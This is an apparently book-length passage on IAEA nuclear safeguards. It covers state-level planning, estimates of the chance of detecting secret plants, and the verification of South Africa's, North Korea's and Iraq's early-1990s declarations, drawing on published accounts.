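The *state-level concept*, a term the agency has used since 2004, is the practice of planning safeguards for the country as a whole. The planning begins with *acquisition path analysis*, in which staff work out every technically plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a weapon. They then set an objective for detecting each step and choose ways of meeting it. For a route based on spent fuel, the plan might look like this:

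| Step the state would take | What the agency tries to detect | How |
|---|---|---|
| Remove spent fuel from a declared reactor | Missing fuel assemblies | Material accounting and inspections |
| Separate the plutonium in a shielded laboratory at a declared research reactor | Undeclared reprocessing | Inspections and checks that the building matches its declared design |
| Turn the plutonium into metal at a secret site | Undeclared processing | Open sources and, if a protocol is in force, complementary access |

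The state has to complete every step, so the agency has several chances to catch it. If the agency had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each of the first two steps and a 10 per cent chance of detecting the third, and these chances were independent, a state would complete all three undetected 22.5 per cent of the time. But if the state built a secret reactor and a secret laboratory as well, and each step carried a 10 per cent risk of detection, it would go undetected 73 per cent of the time. Much of the protection comes from the steps at declared sites, and a state can avoid those sites if it is willing to pay for secret ones.

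The agency ranks its objectives by the state's technical ability to follow each route to a weapon, how close the material is to weapons use, and how many routes include the step. It does not judge whether the state wants a bomb. In 2014 it had plans of this kind for 53 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. By the end of 2019 it had them for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

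### Estimating the chance of finding a secret plant

The 10 per cent figures in the last example are invented, and the agency has no sampling formula that would give real ones. A research group based mainly at Jülich in Germany has tried to supply such numbers. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues treat a country's options as a network, in which points are forms of nuclear material and lines are the processes that turn one form into another. Each process is a diversion from a declared plant, a misuse of one, a secret import or an operation at a secret plant.

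Experts grade every process from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) on difficulty, time and cost, and the average becomes the length of that process's line. Software then finds all the routes to weapons material and adds up the lines along each one. Successfully using the shortest route is worth 1 to the state, and using a route twice as long is worth 0.5. The state chooses a route or complies, and inspectors choose which steps to watch, as in the inspection games described earlier. If exposure means a loss of 1 for the state, the deterrence inequality requires a detection probability above 50 per cent on the shortest route, but only above 33 per cent on one twice as long. The model can also search for the cheapest inspection plan that makes compliance the state's best choice.

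To run it, the group needed detection probabilities for secret plants and imports. They proposed four ways to estimate them.

The simplest way to estimate the chance of detecting violations at secret sites is by analogy. If inspectors using every available measure at declared sites detect 90 per cent of violations, one could assume that a full search for secret sites also detects 90 per cent, and that a search using half the measures detects 45 per cent. Listner and colleagues admit there is hardly any way to check these figures. The analogy is also doubtful because inspectors at a declared plant know where to look.

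Analysts can weigh the evidence more carefully with Bayes' rule. The IAEA has a catalogue of the signs that each nuclear process tends to leave, such as purchases of special equipment, with an estimate of how likely each sign is to appear. Analysts can use it to calculate how strongly a set of signs points to a secret plant, set a threshold for raising the alarm, and simulate how often the evidence from a real plant would fall below that threshold. They still need a prior probability that the plant exists.

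Past cases could provide an estimate of the agency's detection rate without a prior, by dividing the number of violations it detected by the total number, including those it missed. But there are few known violations, and the total leaves out any that nobody has discovered. If, for example, there had been ten secret programmes, the agency might have found four and others exposed three, while three remained secret. The calculation would then give a detection rate of four in seven, or 57 per cent, when the true rate was 40 per cent.

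The group's last method divides the agency's work on information into planning, collection, processing, analysis and reporting, and estimates the chance that each stage loses the evidence. If every stage had a 10 per cent chance of failure, the agency would detect a secret plant 59 per cent of the time. The method helps find the weak stage, although the estimate for each stage is again a matter of judgement.

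None of these methods produces a reliable figure for the IAEA's chance of finding a secret plant. The agency's project on performance targets, mentioned in the probability section, faces the same difficulty. The numbers are more useful for testing a plan. If the plan still looks best when the assumed detection probability falls from 45 to 10 per cent, the uncertainty matters little to the decision. If another plan then looks better, planners know which estimate they need to improve.

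### Objections to judging states individually

When the IAEA presented the state-level concept to its Board in September 2013, several governments had questions. The agency held six technical meetings with them between January and July 2014 and then published a longer explanation, much of it about objectivity and equal treatment.

A plan written for one country gives officials more discretion than a list that applies to every reactor, and a government might suspect that officials will use that discretion against unpopular states. The agency replied that it considers only six factors and rules out political considerations. The factors are the type of agreement and the current conclusion about the state, its nuclear industry and related technical capabilities, the quality of its national accounting system, the safeguards measures that are practicable there, its cooperation, and the agency's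 past experience in the country. Cooperation includes, for instance, whether reports arrive complete and on time. Committees review every new plan.

These rules limit discretion but do not remove it. Two officials can agree that a report was four months late but disagree about how many extra inspections that justifies. The agency also has to judge whether an odd finding has an innocent explanation. The governments concerned cannot see all the evidence, because other governments provide some of it in confidence.

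The complaint about unequal treatment is weaker. The same general objectives apply to all states with the same type of agreement, though the number of inspections varies. The 1972 model agreement already required the agency to take account of the characteristics of a state's nuclear industry when planning routine inspections. Identical inspections would not verify a country with a reprocessing laboratory as thoroughly as one without.

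Equal treatment makes it hard to express the yearly conclusion as a probability. A clean result has to be combined with a prior, as explained in the probability section. Listner and colleagues note that a non-discriminatory method would have to give every state the same prior, and that this would hardly be realistic. The IAEA avoids the problem by asking whether the evidence meets a common standard and leaving each government to add its own view of the state's intentions.

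Critics of the Jülich approach could fairly call a figure such as 45 per cent false precision. The group answers that the agency has to divide its budget between declared sites, where it can calculate detection probabilities, and the search for secret ones. If the agency refuses to estimate its chance of finding secret sites, it still divides the budget, but nobody can examine the assumption behind the split. This is a good reason to use such figures in planning, but it does not justify publishing one as a measure of how safe a country is.

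### What "no indication" means

For a state with the broader conclusion, the Safeguards Statement reports "no indication" of diversion and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". It then concludes, "on this basis", that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. How well the lack of indications supports this conclusion about the state depends on how likely the agency was to notice a violation.

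The IAEA can draw the narrower conclusion about a state that it believes has broken its agreement. In its report for 2019, the agency concluded that Syria's declared material remained in peaceful activities. In the same report, it repeated its assessment that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The two findings are compatible because the conclusion covered only what Syria had declared.

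The IAEA can report "no indication" of a proliferation concern even when some checks turn up problems. In 2019 the accounts at 21 sections of plants contained statistically significant gaps or biased trends, which the agency attributed to poor measurements or bookkeeping. Three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities, so the agency could not verify that those facilities held no undeclared material. It resolved one of the three cases that year. It still found no indication that, in its judgement, raised a proliferation concern. Poor bookkeeping often does explain a gap, but a state that was diverting material would want the agency to accept the same explanation.

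The broader conclusion is better evidence, since the agency has looked for secret activity and found none. In the earlier illustration of 200 states, 100 are honest, 50 hide material at a listed site and 50 at a secret one. If inspectors catch every cheat at a listed site and the agency has a 90 per cent chance of finding a secret site, a state that passes has a 5 per cent probability of cheating. That probability rises to 22 per cent if the chance of finding a secret site is 45 per cent, to 29 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent, and to 33 per cent with no search for secret sites.

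Repeated evaluations may increase confidence. If each yearly evaluation had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the secret site, ten broader conclusions in a row would reduce the probability of cheating from 29 per cent to 5. If the site escaped the first evaluation because it was deep underground and its staff bought nothing abroad, it would probably escape the next nine for the same reasons, and the probability would stay near 29. Real cases probably lie between these two. A run of yearly conclusions adds most when the agency has gained new means of detection over that time, such as a more sensitive laboratory instrument or another country's export records.

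## South Africa and North Korea: two first declarations checked in the early 1990s

The IAEA's first two investigations into whether a declaration was complete took place at almost the same time. South Africa's safeguards agreement entered into force in September 1991 and North Korea's in April 1992. Both countries had run nuclear plants for years outside full inspection, so inspectors had to check an opening stock that no outsider had ever measured. Some of the same people worked on both cases, and in both they found that the figures did not agree. By September 1993 they had explained most of the difference that mattered in South Africa, but they never got that far in North Korea.

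### South Africa's report and its old records

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted its initial report on 30 October, listing the nuclear material it had held a month earlier. The list included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, although the country's only domestic use for it was a small research reactor. This raised questions, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* by Kelley (2020), an American weapons engineer who later inspected the programme for the IAEA. The agency's member states had asked its director general, Hans Blix, to verify that the inventory was complete.

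Between December 1991 and August 1992 a team of senior inspectors met South African officials five times. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the state's Atomic Energy Corporation first offered the operating records of its Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had produced the highly enriched uranium and had closed in 1990. The team welcomed the offer but did not think it was enough. South Africa then agreed to supply the plant's accounts and its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a larger plant that enriched uranium for a power station, and a history of all movements of nuclear material, including imports.

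The inspectors were lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, because safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years. The pilot plant made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of almost two years after August 1979. If the corporation had thrown out everything older than five years, the rest would have covered about three of the roughly ten years of production.

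The records were too extensive to read in full, so the team checked them at random for consistency, then studied closely the periods when output had risen or fallen. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's set of conversations with former inspectors, one inspector recalls reconstructing 15 years of operation with hand calculators.

An operator could have forged the records, so the inspectors took samples of paper and ink out of the country. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated them separately, and all got the right dates. The inspector who did the calculations had not doubted the records, because the people who kept them had individual habits that he thought nobody could fake. A forger would also have had to make 15 years of production figures agree with the electricity readings. But those readings did not cover the uranium for the first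 bomb, which the plant made in 1978 and 1979.

### The gap in the uranium-235 balance

An enrichment plant creates no uranium-235, so a material balance for that isotope should close. The team's balance for the pilot plant did not close, and the IAEA did not publish the size of the gap.

Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, explained why the sum was so difficult. The plant left behind more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, which together held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product. Managers had considered this material almost worthless, so nobody had mixed the contents of the cylinders evenly or analysed them accurately.

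A hypothetical example shows how much a small error in the recorded enrichment of depleted uranium can matter. To make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, a plant that leaves 0.5 per cent uranium-235 in its depleted uranium needs about 424 kg of natural uranium. This contains 3.0 kg of uranium-235, of which 0.9 kg goes into the product and 2.1 kg into the depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium contains 0.45 per cent but the books record 0.5, the books overstate the uranium-235 by 0.21 kg for each kilogram of product. After 300 kg of product, the error comes to 63 kg of uranium-235, or two and a half significant quantities, even if nobody has taken anything, and an error of this kind could hide a real theft.

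The team therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the cylinders. It compared transfers between plants with the feed and product registers, electricity consumption and records of which machines had been running. All of these records agreed with each other and with the declared output. The amount of highly enriched uranium in the initial report also matched the amount the pilot plant had recorded sending to the conversion and fuel plants.

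Two weaknesses remained. The larger enrichment plant also had a gap in its material balance, and South Africa withheld the shipping papers for uranium it had imported without safeguards, to protect its suppliers. Unrecorded imports could have supplied undeclared production. The team's samples showed no sign that imported low-enriched uranium had gone into the enrichment plants, but this check did not cover imports of natural uranium.

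### What "no evidence" meant in September 1992

In September 1992 the team reported that it had found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of material was incomplete, though it reported the unexplained gaps in the same document. It considered the declared amounts consistent with the historical records, given the poor accounting of the time, but the physical balance was still unresolved.

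The inspectors had also asked to see places that were not on South Africa's list. Acting on information they had received, they went to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building, about 20 metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts told them that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team took environmental samples in and around the building and found no evidence that anyone had used the place to test nuclear explosives.

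The building covered a shaft 391 metres deep, which South Africa had drilled in the 1970s for a nuclear test. Stumpf confirms that workers put up the shed over the shaft in 1987. Kelley writes that the South Africans called it a garage and had put a stand for draining engine oil over the shaft, but the inspectors found the shaft anyway. He dates the first visit and this cover story to 1993. But the 1992 report already records a visit, and a cover story makes more sense before South Africa revealed its bombs than after. Most likely, the inspectors stood beside the shaft in 1992 without knowing it.

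Their finding about Vastrap was still literally true, since South Africa never carried out a test there. Environmental samples can reveal traces of an explosion, but an unused shaft leaves none, so samples would have come back clean whether the site was an ordinary target range or a finished test site. The team could have told the difference only by looking under the ramp.

Much the same happened at Building 5000, on the corporation's main site at Pelindaba. South African officials described it as an abandoned "general purpose critical facility", a place for studying chain reactions in assemblies of nuclear material. This was accurate but left out the building's purpose. Kelley counts it among the most important buildings in the early development of the bomb. By 1992 it was empty apart from some old equipment and radioactive waste, and the inspectors had no particular reason to question the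 officials' description.

South Africa did not break its safeguards agreement by keeping its former weapons programme secret. Staff had melted down the uranium from the bombs and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the agreement entered into force. They had also cleared the bomb factory of nuclear material by then. Stumpf argues that the treaty applies only from the day a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended. He is right about the law, and the finding on nuclear material held up.

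But the inspectors could not have known in September 1992 that the bombs were gone. A government that had kept one would have given the same answers at Vastrap and Building 5000. The strongest argument against a hidden bomb was the accounting of enriched uranium, though it still had a gap. A bomb needs material that the pilot plant would have had to produce.

The amount of uranium South Africa declared had already revealed its weapons programme. Demetrius Perricos, who led the later check of the dismantled weapons, says in the PNNL conversations that nobody makes so much just to fuel a research reactor. He was glad that South Africa admitted the programme, "because otherwise we would have to say it". The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the 1992 report had mentioned no sign of a weapons programme.

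### Six bombs and a second look at the plant

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. South Africa had completed six devices and left a seventh unfinished. Two IAEA inspectors were already in the country, working on open questions from the year before, and they visited the bomb factory the next day.

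The inspectors now had to establish that there had been no more than seven devices and that all the uranium from them was back under safeguards, which made the gap at the pilot plant more important. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes four further visits by members of the team, who went back through particular periods of operation and the shutdowns between them. They examined many thousands of operating records and received copies of several thousand.

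Some of the new material concerned losses. The plant mixed uranium hexafluoride, the gas it enriched, with hydrogen. Technical reports from its working life described chemical losses specific to this mixture and the plant's materials. The worst case came in August 1979 when, according to Stumpf, the two gases reacted throughout the plant and shut it down until the following April. Uranium that forms solid deposits in the pipes ends up in neither the product nor the depleted cylinders, so an inspector who does not know about the accident sees a shortfall.

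The team also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, given its design and the time it had run. The result was consistent with the declared amount. This check is valuable because it does not depend on the badly measured cylinders. To make another 50 kg in secret, the operators would have needed extra running time and would have had to remove or falsify the records of it.

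In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the gap at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially. Allowing for normal uncertainties, the agency now found it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium leaving the plant was consistent with the uranium that had entered. The gap at the larger plant remained. The agency had given it a lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

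By then the IAEA had sent 22 monthly inspection missions to South Africa and carried out more than 150 inspections of individual places. It explained the gap by going back to the old records, with the people who had run the plant available to answer questions. Most of the visits implemented ordinary safeguards, and more of them would not have explained it.

An audit of the transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs, showed that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could follow Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault comparing papers. The South Africans had kept parts of the bombs, and the inspectors matched the numbers on those parts to the log books that recorded how each device had been built.

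### The records that were destroyed

On 17 March 1993 De Klerk had ordered the weapons documents destroyed, and staff finished the work on 23 March, the day before his speech. When the IAEA team came back in April, it found detailed records of the highly enriched uranium removed from the bombs, but only short handwritten lists of the other parts. Nobody had recorded how the first device or the experimental ones were taken apart. There were no accounts of the natural and depleted uranium used in the programme, because both organisations had treated it as ordinary metal.

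The inspectors then recommended that South Africa destroy most of what was left, because drawings and log books could help someone rebuild a bomb. The team asked South Africa to keep the archive for three months in case of further questions. Perricos remembers filling big trucks with papers, driving them into the desert and burning them.

The agency's own notes did not survive much better. It had refused to share them with member states, so there was no second set. Kelley writes that the IAEA could find almost none of them in 2004, and that a file clerk destroyed some rediscovered papers in 2009. The first lesson in Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, is not to destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analysed. This does conflict with the wish to keep bomb designs out of circulation, but three months was short. If both sides had sealed the papers and stored them for ten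 years, the designs would have been protected and there would have been something left to check.

South Africa's openness also had limits. It had agreed with the IAEA beforehand that inspectors could not ask about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley describes a further limit at the Somchem munitions plant near Cape Town. The hosts showed his team a publicity film, in which the inspectors noticed workers winding carbon fibre into tubes for missiles. The same technique is used to make rotors for enrichment centrifuges. The inspectors asked to see the workshop, but the hosts refused.

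This does not fit with the IAEA's reports that South Africa opened every facility the team asked to visit. The agency did know about the centrifuge programme, since the 1992 team had seen rotors and test stands at Pelindaba and heard that the work had stopped. Kelley complains that the agency did not pursue the matter. He writes that the programme's equipment and documents later disappeared, and that many South Africans became involved with the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

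### How much uranium, and when the file closed

Outsiders cannot repeat the IAEA's calculation. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that South Africa declared its stock to the agency but never published the exact figures. Press reports in September 1992 put the output of highly enriched uranium at more than 200 kg, and Kelley says only that there were hundreds of kilograms. South African History Online writes that the destruction of programme records complicated the accounting, and some researchers still question the total.

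These doubts are hard to weigh without a published figure. If the stock was 400 kg, an error of 5 per cent would be 20 kg, less than one significant quantity, while an error of 20 per cent would be 80 kg, which would matter a great deal. The agency knew which of these was closer to the truth and judged the remainder acceptable, but everyone else has to rely on its judgement.

The formal process went on much longer than the investigation. Inspectors monitored machine tools from the bomb factory until 2004. South Africa accepted an Additional Protocol in 2002 and first received the broader conclusion, that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use, for 2010. Waste took the longest because there were thousands of drums, some of them on a hill full of cobras. Kelley reports that the analysis of some waste containing highly enriched uranium lasted until 2012, so the IAEA reached its conclusion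 before it had finished measuring all the material. The unmeasured waste was an accounting problem, and nobody thought it concealed a bomb.

### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. It declared a very small amount of plutonium, separated in 1990 in a building at Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The building was 180 metres long and six storeys high. When Blix visited in May, he found it about 80 per cent complete, with less than half its equipment installed, and said that it would count as a reprocessing plant if completed.

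The fullest technical account of what followed is Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994). The North Koreans said that some fuel rods in the small Yongbyon reactor had been damaged, and that they had removed these and reprocessed them in a single campaign. They said the rods held about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the plant recovered about 90 and lost the rest in waste and equipment. Albright calculated that this would take about 70 of the nearly 8,000 rods in the reactor.

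Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste and the dust inside the plant's glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States helped analyse the samples, using a technique developed for Iraq after the Gulf War that can work with a few millionths of a billionth of a gram. By July 1992 the results had begun to contradict the declaration.

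Part of the evidence concerned dates. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 13.2 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. If x is the amount of americium and y the remaining plutonium-241, the time in years is

t = −(1/0.053) × ln( y / (x + y) )

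Americium should make up about 8 per cent of the combined americium and plutonium-241 in a sample analysed one and a half years after separation, about 12 per cent after two and a half years, and about 17 per cent after three and a half. A single campaign in the spring of 1990 should have given every sample about the same date, but the IAEA's samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

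Albright objects that the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and so distorted the dates. But the IAEA also sampled nearby surfaces where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency.

The mixture of plutonium isotopes gave a separate check. It depends on the fuel's irradiation and chemical separation does not change it, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same mixture. In North Korea, the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared plutonium. The fuel also appeared to have been irradiated more than the North Koreans had stated.

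Blix explained the mismatch to the UN Security Council in April 1993, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). He compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves that do not match. He said there should be other plutonium somewhere that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium.

North Korea replied that in 1975 it had separated a few grams of plutonium from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and that the old waste had mixed with the new. This could explain why the waste did not match the plutonium, but not the glove boxes, which never held that waste, or the separate dates. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the inconsistencies might have innocent causes, but not these two. North Korea provided few operating records to support its account.

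### Why nobody could tell grams from kilograms

The samples showed that North Korea had processed more fuel than it declared, but Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not determine whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The analysis measured proportions, which do not depend on quantity. One gram of plutonium has the same mix of isotopes and the same age as ten kilograms from the same fuel.

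IAEA inspectors considered two explanations for the extra plutonium. If it came from the research reactor, there were at most a few tens of grams. If the operators had taken more fuel rods out of the larger reactor, there could be several kilograms.

To work out the amount of plutonium, the inspectors needed to know how much waste there was. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist and easy to hide, but Blix said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. By that rule, the declared 90 grams would produce about 18 cubic metres. Ten kilograms would produce 2,000 cubic metres, nearly enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool, and tanks would have had to be built to hold it.

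Without the waste, Albright estimated the amount of plutonium from the reactor's operation. American officials had said that the reactor shut down in 1989. The defence secretary put the shutdown at 100 days, and another official later said it was closer to 70.

| Step | Low | High | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel that the operators could have removed in 1989 | 25 tonnes | 50 tonnes | Length of the shutdown, and how fast similar British reactors unloaded |
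| Plutonium in that fuel, at about 0.285 kg per tonne | 7 kg | 14 kg | Isotopes in the IAEA's samples |
| Plutonium separated, if the plant recovered 90 per cent | 6 kg | 13 kg | Assumption |

This range of 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, became the best-known figure in the dispute. It is not a measurement with a margin of error, because the inspectors' samples contributed only the middle row of the table. The shutdown gave the operators time to remove half the fuel or more, but it does not prove that they did. Albright treats the range as the most credible upper estimate and the declared 100 grams as the lower limit, a difference of more than a hundredfold at the extremes. He also warned that official estimates might be too high, because no one wanted to underestimate how much plutonium North Korea had.

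### The special inspection that never happened

In the autumn of 1992 the IAEA received satellite pictures of two places near the Radiochemical Laboratory that looked like waste stores. One had the pattern of round and square holes found at waste sites beside other Soviet-supplied research reactors, including one near Baghdad. Later pictures showed that workers had covered it with earth, planted trees on top and removed the road.

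Inspectors had already been inside the other one, a building 150 metres from the laboratory. Two of them visited it in September 1992, after North Korea had invited IAEA officials to see any site they wished, listed or not. They saw one storey with military equipment in it. Older pictures showed two storeys, the lower one since buried by landscaping, and trenches that might have held pipes leading from the laboratory. As at Vastrap, inspectors had visited the right place and seen nothing wrong because the important part was under the floor. This time they could tell from the old photographs where to look next.

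The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what happened when the agency asked to return. In November and December Blix requested an informal visit, hoping North Korea would accept this more easily than a formal inspection. North Korean officials replied that the buildings were military. Another mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 failed to gain access. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites, the first the IAEA had ever requested for an undeclared place. On 25 February the Board of Governors supported him without a vote and called access "essential and urgent".

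On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that the country was violating its safeguards agreement and reported the case to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, days before it would have taken effect, but did not open the sites.

North Korea objected that the request relied on intelligence from the United States, with which it was still formally at war. It said that if it gave way, the Americans would "demand the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow". An honest state could have made the same objection, but several facts made this refusal stronger evidence of cheating. Both sites lay inside a nuclear research centre. Samples had already contradicted the declaration before anybody asked to see the sites. The IAEA wanted only to look at the basement and take samples, and it offered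 to discuss ways of protecting military secrets.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 30 per cent of honest states would refuse such an inspection, and 90 per cent of states hiding waste would. A refusal then triples the odds that a state is hiding waste, so someone who had thought this 50 per cent likely would now think it 75 per cent likely. But even someone the refusal made certain would have learned nothing about how much plutonium there was, which inspectors could determine only from the waste.

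Kelley concludes that the IAEA has in practice given up its right to special inspections by hardly ever using it. He counts two uses in some 50 years, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea. The agency prefers "transparency visits", which both sides can call voluntary. The Board defended the right in 1993, so it still exists in law. But inspectors cannot use it to force their way in, and a government that has something to hide can refuse and accept the consequences. For North Korea, these were a report to the Security Council in 1993 and the loss of about $250,000 a year in technical aid a year later.

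### The fuel that could have settled it

The IAEA had a second chance to settle the question in the spring of 1994, when North Korea stopped the reactor to replace its fuel. North Korea had always said that nearly all the original fuel from 1986 was still inside. If this was true, the operators could not have removed kilograms of plutonium in 1989. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions in the core to determine whether they had been there for eight years.

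Inspectors needed to know each rod's position because rods near the centre of the core receive several times as much irradiation as those at the edge. A lightly irradiated rod might be a recent replacement or might have spent eight years at the edge. North Korea refused to let inspectors choose rods during the unloading. It offered to let them sample rods from the storage pond afterwards, when nobody would know which part of the core each had come from, and the IAEA declined.

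North Korea had told the IAEA that unloading the fuel would take two months. The operators worked around the clock, using an extra unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed. Later cooperation could not restore that evidence, because it depended on the rods' positions in the reactor, which were lost once the rods were removed.

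President Clinton announced on 22 June that North Korea had agreed to freeze its programme, after former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to confirm that nobody reloaded the reactor or reprocessed the fuel from it. Albright estimated that this fuel contained 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg. The inspectors could not investigate what had happened before 1992. In an article published by the IAEA (2003), former agency official Richard Hooper wrote that the agency still could not conclude whether the initial report was complete.

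North Korea expelled the inspectors at its frozen plants at the end of 2002. It later allowed a partial return, then expelled inspectors again in April 2009. Since then the IAEA has monitored Yongbyon mainly through satellite images.

### Why one gap shrank and the other did not

Hooper wrote that South Africa kept cooperating through a long and difficult process, while North Korea's cooperation faded as problems appeared. As he noted, verifying an initial report may require access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to provide. Cooperation also partly reflects what a state has to hide. South Africa had put all its weapons uranium into the declared stock before the inspectors arrived, so an accurate account could not harm it. If North Korea had kept several kilograms of plutonium, opening the waste sites would have forced it either to surrender the material or to admit that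 it had lied.

South African officials also cooperated without being fully candid. They handed over thousands of production records but let the inspectors believe that a test shaft at Vastrap was a workshop. The inspectors were right to trust the uranium accounts, because they could check them against electricity readings, the age of the ink and the plant's capacity. They had no comparable evidence for checking what they were told about Vastrap.

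The two discrepancies also differed. South Africa's was a single uncertain number, which became smaller with better information about losses and measurements. North Korea's was a contradiction between the declaration and the samples. Further analysis of the same samples might have made the contradiction clearer, but the inspectors needed to visit new locations to determine the missing quantity.

South Africa's willingness to cooperate would not have been enough to verify its declaration if it had destroyed its old records. The pilot plant had left physical evidence, but mostly in those badly measured cylinders, so the IAEA would probably still be reporting an unexplained gap. North Korea would not have needed good records, because inspectors could have calculated how much plutonium had passed through its plant from the volume and concentration of the reprocessing waste.

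If nobody has moved or diluted the waste, inspectors could still sample it, with better methods than they had in 1992. The result would matter less now, because the disputed kilograms are a small part of the stock North Korea is thought to have. But it would give inspectors a fixed starting point for any new declaration.

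## Iraq, 1991 to 2004: inspections later compared with what was there

A later search of Iraq checked what the inspectors had concluded there, which nobody has done for the 1992 inspections in North Korea. The IAEA inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and again from November 2002 to March 2003, when it reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. An American-led invasion began days later. The United States then set up the Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,500 people according to the National Security Archive, to look for weapons of mass destruction. The group published its main report in 2004.

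### The declaration of April 1991

Security Council resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War, gave Iraq 15 days to declare everything connected with nuclear weapons and gave inspectors access to any site and any person. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

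Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 listed only nuclear material already under safeguards, 23 buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre and a plant that processed uranium ore. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* (1998), a compilation of UN documents by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the omissions: two uranium conversion plants, two electromagnetic enrichment plants, two centrifuge sites and two sites for developing and making the weapon itself. The items Iraq did declare were real, so the check on correctness went well even though the declaration left out almost the entire weapons programme. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), Iraqi staff readily showed inspectors the pits that held nuclear material and helped them verify it, so "the initial omens looked good".

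The largest omission was electromagnetic isotope separation. Machines called calutrons use huge magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and because uranium-235 is slightly lighter, it curves more sharply and lands in a separate collector. The United States had used the method in the 1940s and then largely abandoned it, so few Western analysts would have recognised it in a photograph. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes how Iraq disguised the main plant at Tarmiya. The plant had no security fence, and its electricity came through a buried cable from a substation several kilometres away. Iraqi officials called the plant a test site for transformers.

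In June 1991 a human source identified some saucer-shaped objects that had puzzled American analysts. They were calutron magnets, which Iraq was moving around the country on lorries. On 28 June inspectors caught up with a convoy leaving a military base at Fallujah and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. On 7 July Iraq submitted a much longer declaration but still concealed the purpose of its weapons centre at Al Atheer.

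In September the inspectors raided offices in Baghdad for documents. Iraqi officials took back most of the first batch, kept it for six hours and removed the weapons design group's files. The inspectors had kept a few papers that proved what Al Atheer was for, and they held on to a second batch through a four-day stand-off in a car park. Kelley, who worked on the Iraqi inspections, says that two progress reports among the papers guided the inspectors for years. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research.

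Tucker calls this pattern "cheat and retreat". Iraqi officials tried to work out what the inspectors knew, declared that much, and described each new version as complete. The declarations therefore came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. Agreement between such a declaration and the inspectors' findings is almost worthless as evidence, because the state has based the declaration on what it thinks they know. The inspectors responded by keeping some of what they knew to themselves.

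Inspectors could still miss things they had good reason to suspect. In October 1991 a senior Iraqi official denied in two written statements that Iraq had ever tried to enrich uranium with lasers. Iraq had tried so many other methods that inspectors found this hard to believe, but the IAEA had no evidence to justify investigating further. The IAEA reopened the matter in May 1994, when other governments supplied information that Iraq had invested heavily in laser enrichment.

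### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised all of Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq hurried to disclose what he might reveal, and gave the inspectors large quantities of documents on centrifuges and bomb design.

The papers and new declarations revealed that Iraq had tried to recover highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel for a "crash programme". It had planned to take the fuel from stocks under IAEA safeguards. The agency had since accounted for all of the fuel and removed the last of it from Iraq in February 1994. But counting fuel could not have revealed a plan to divert it, and four years of unusually intrusive inspections had not revealed it either.

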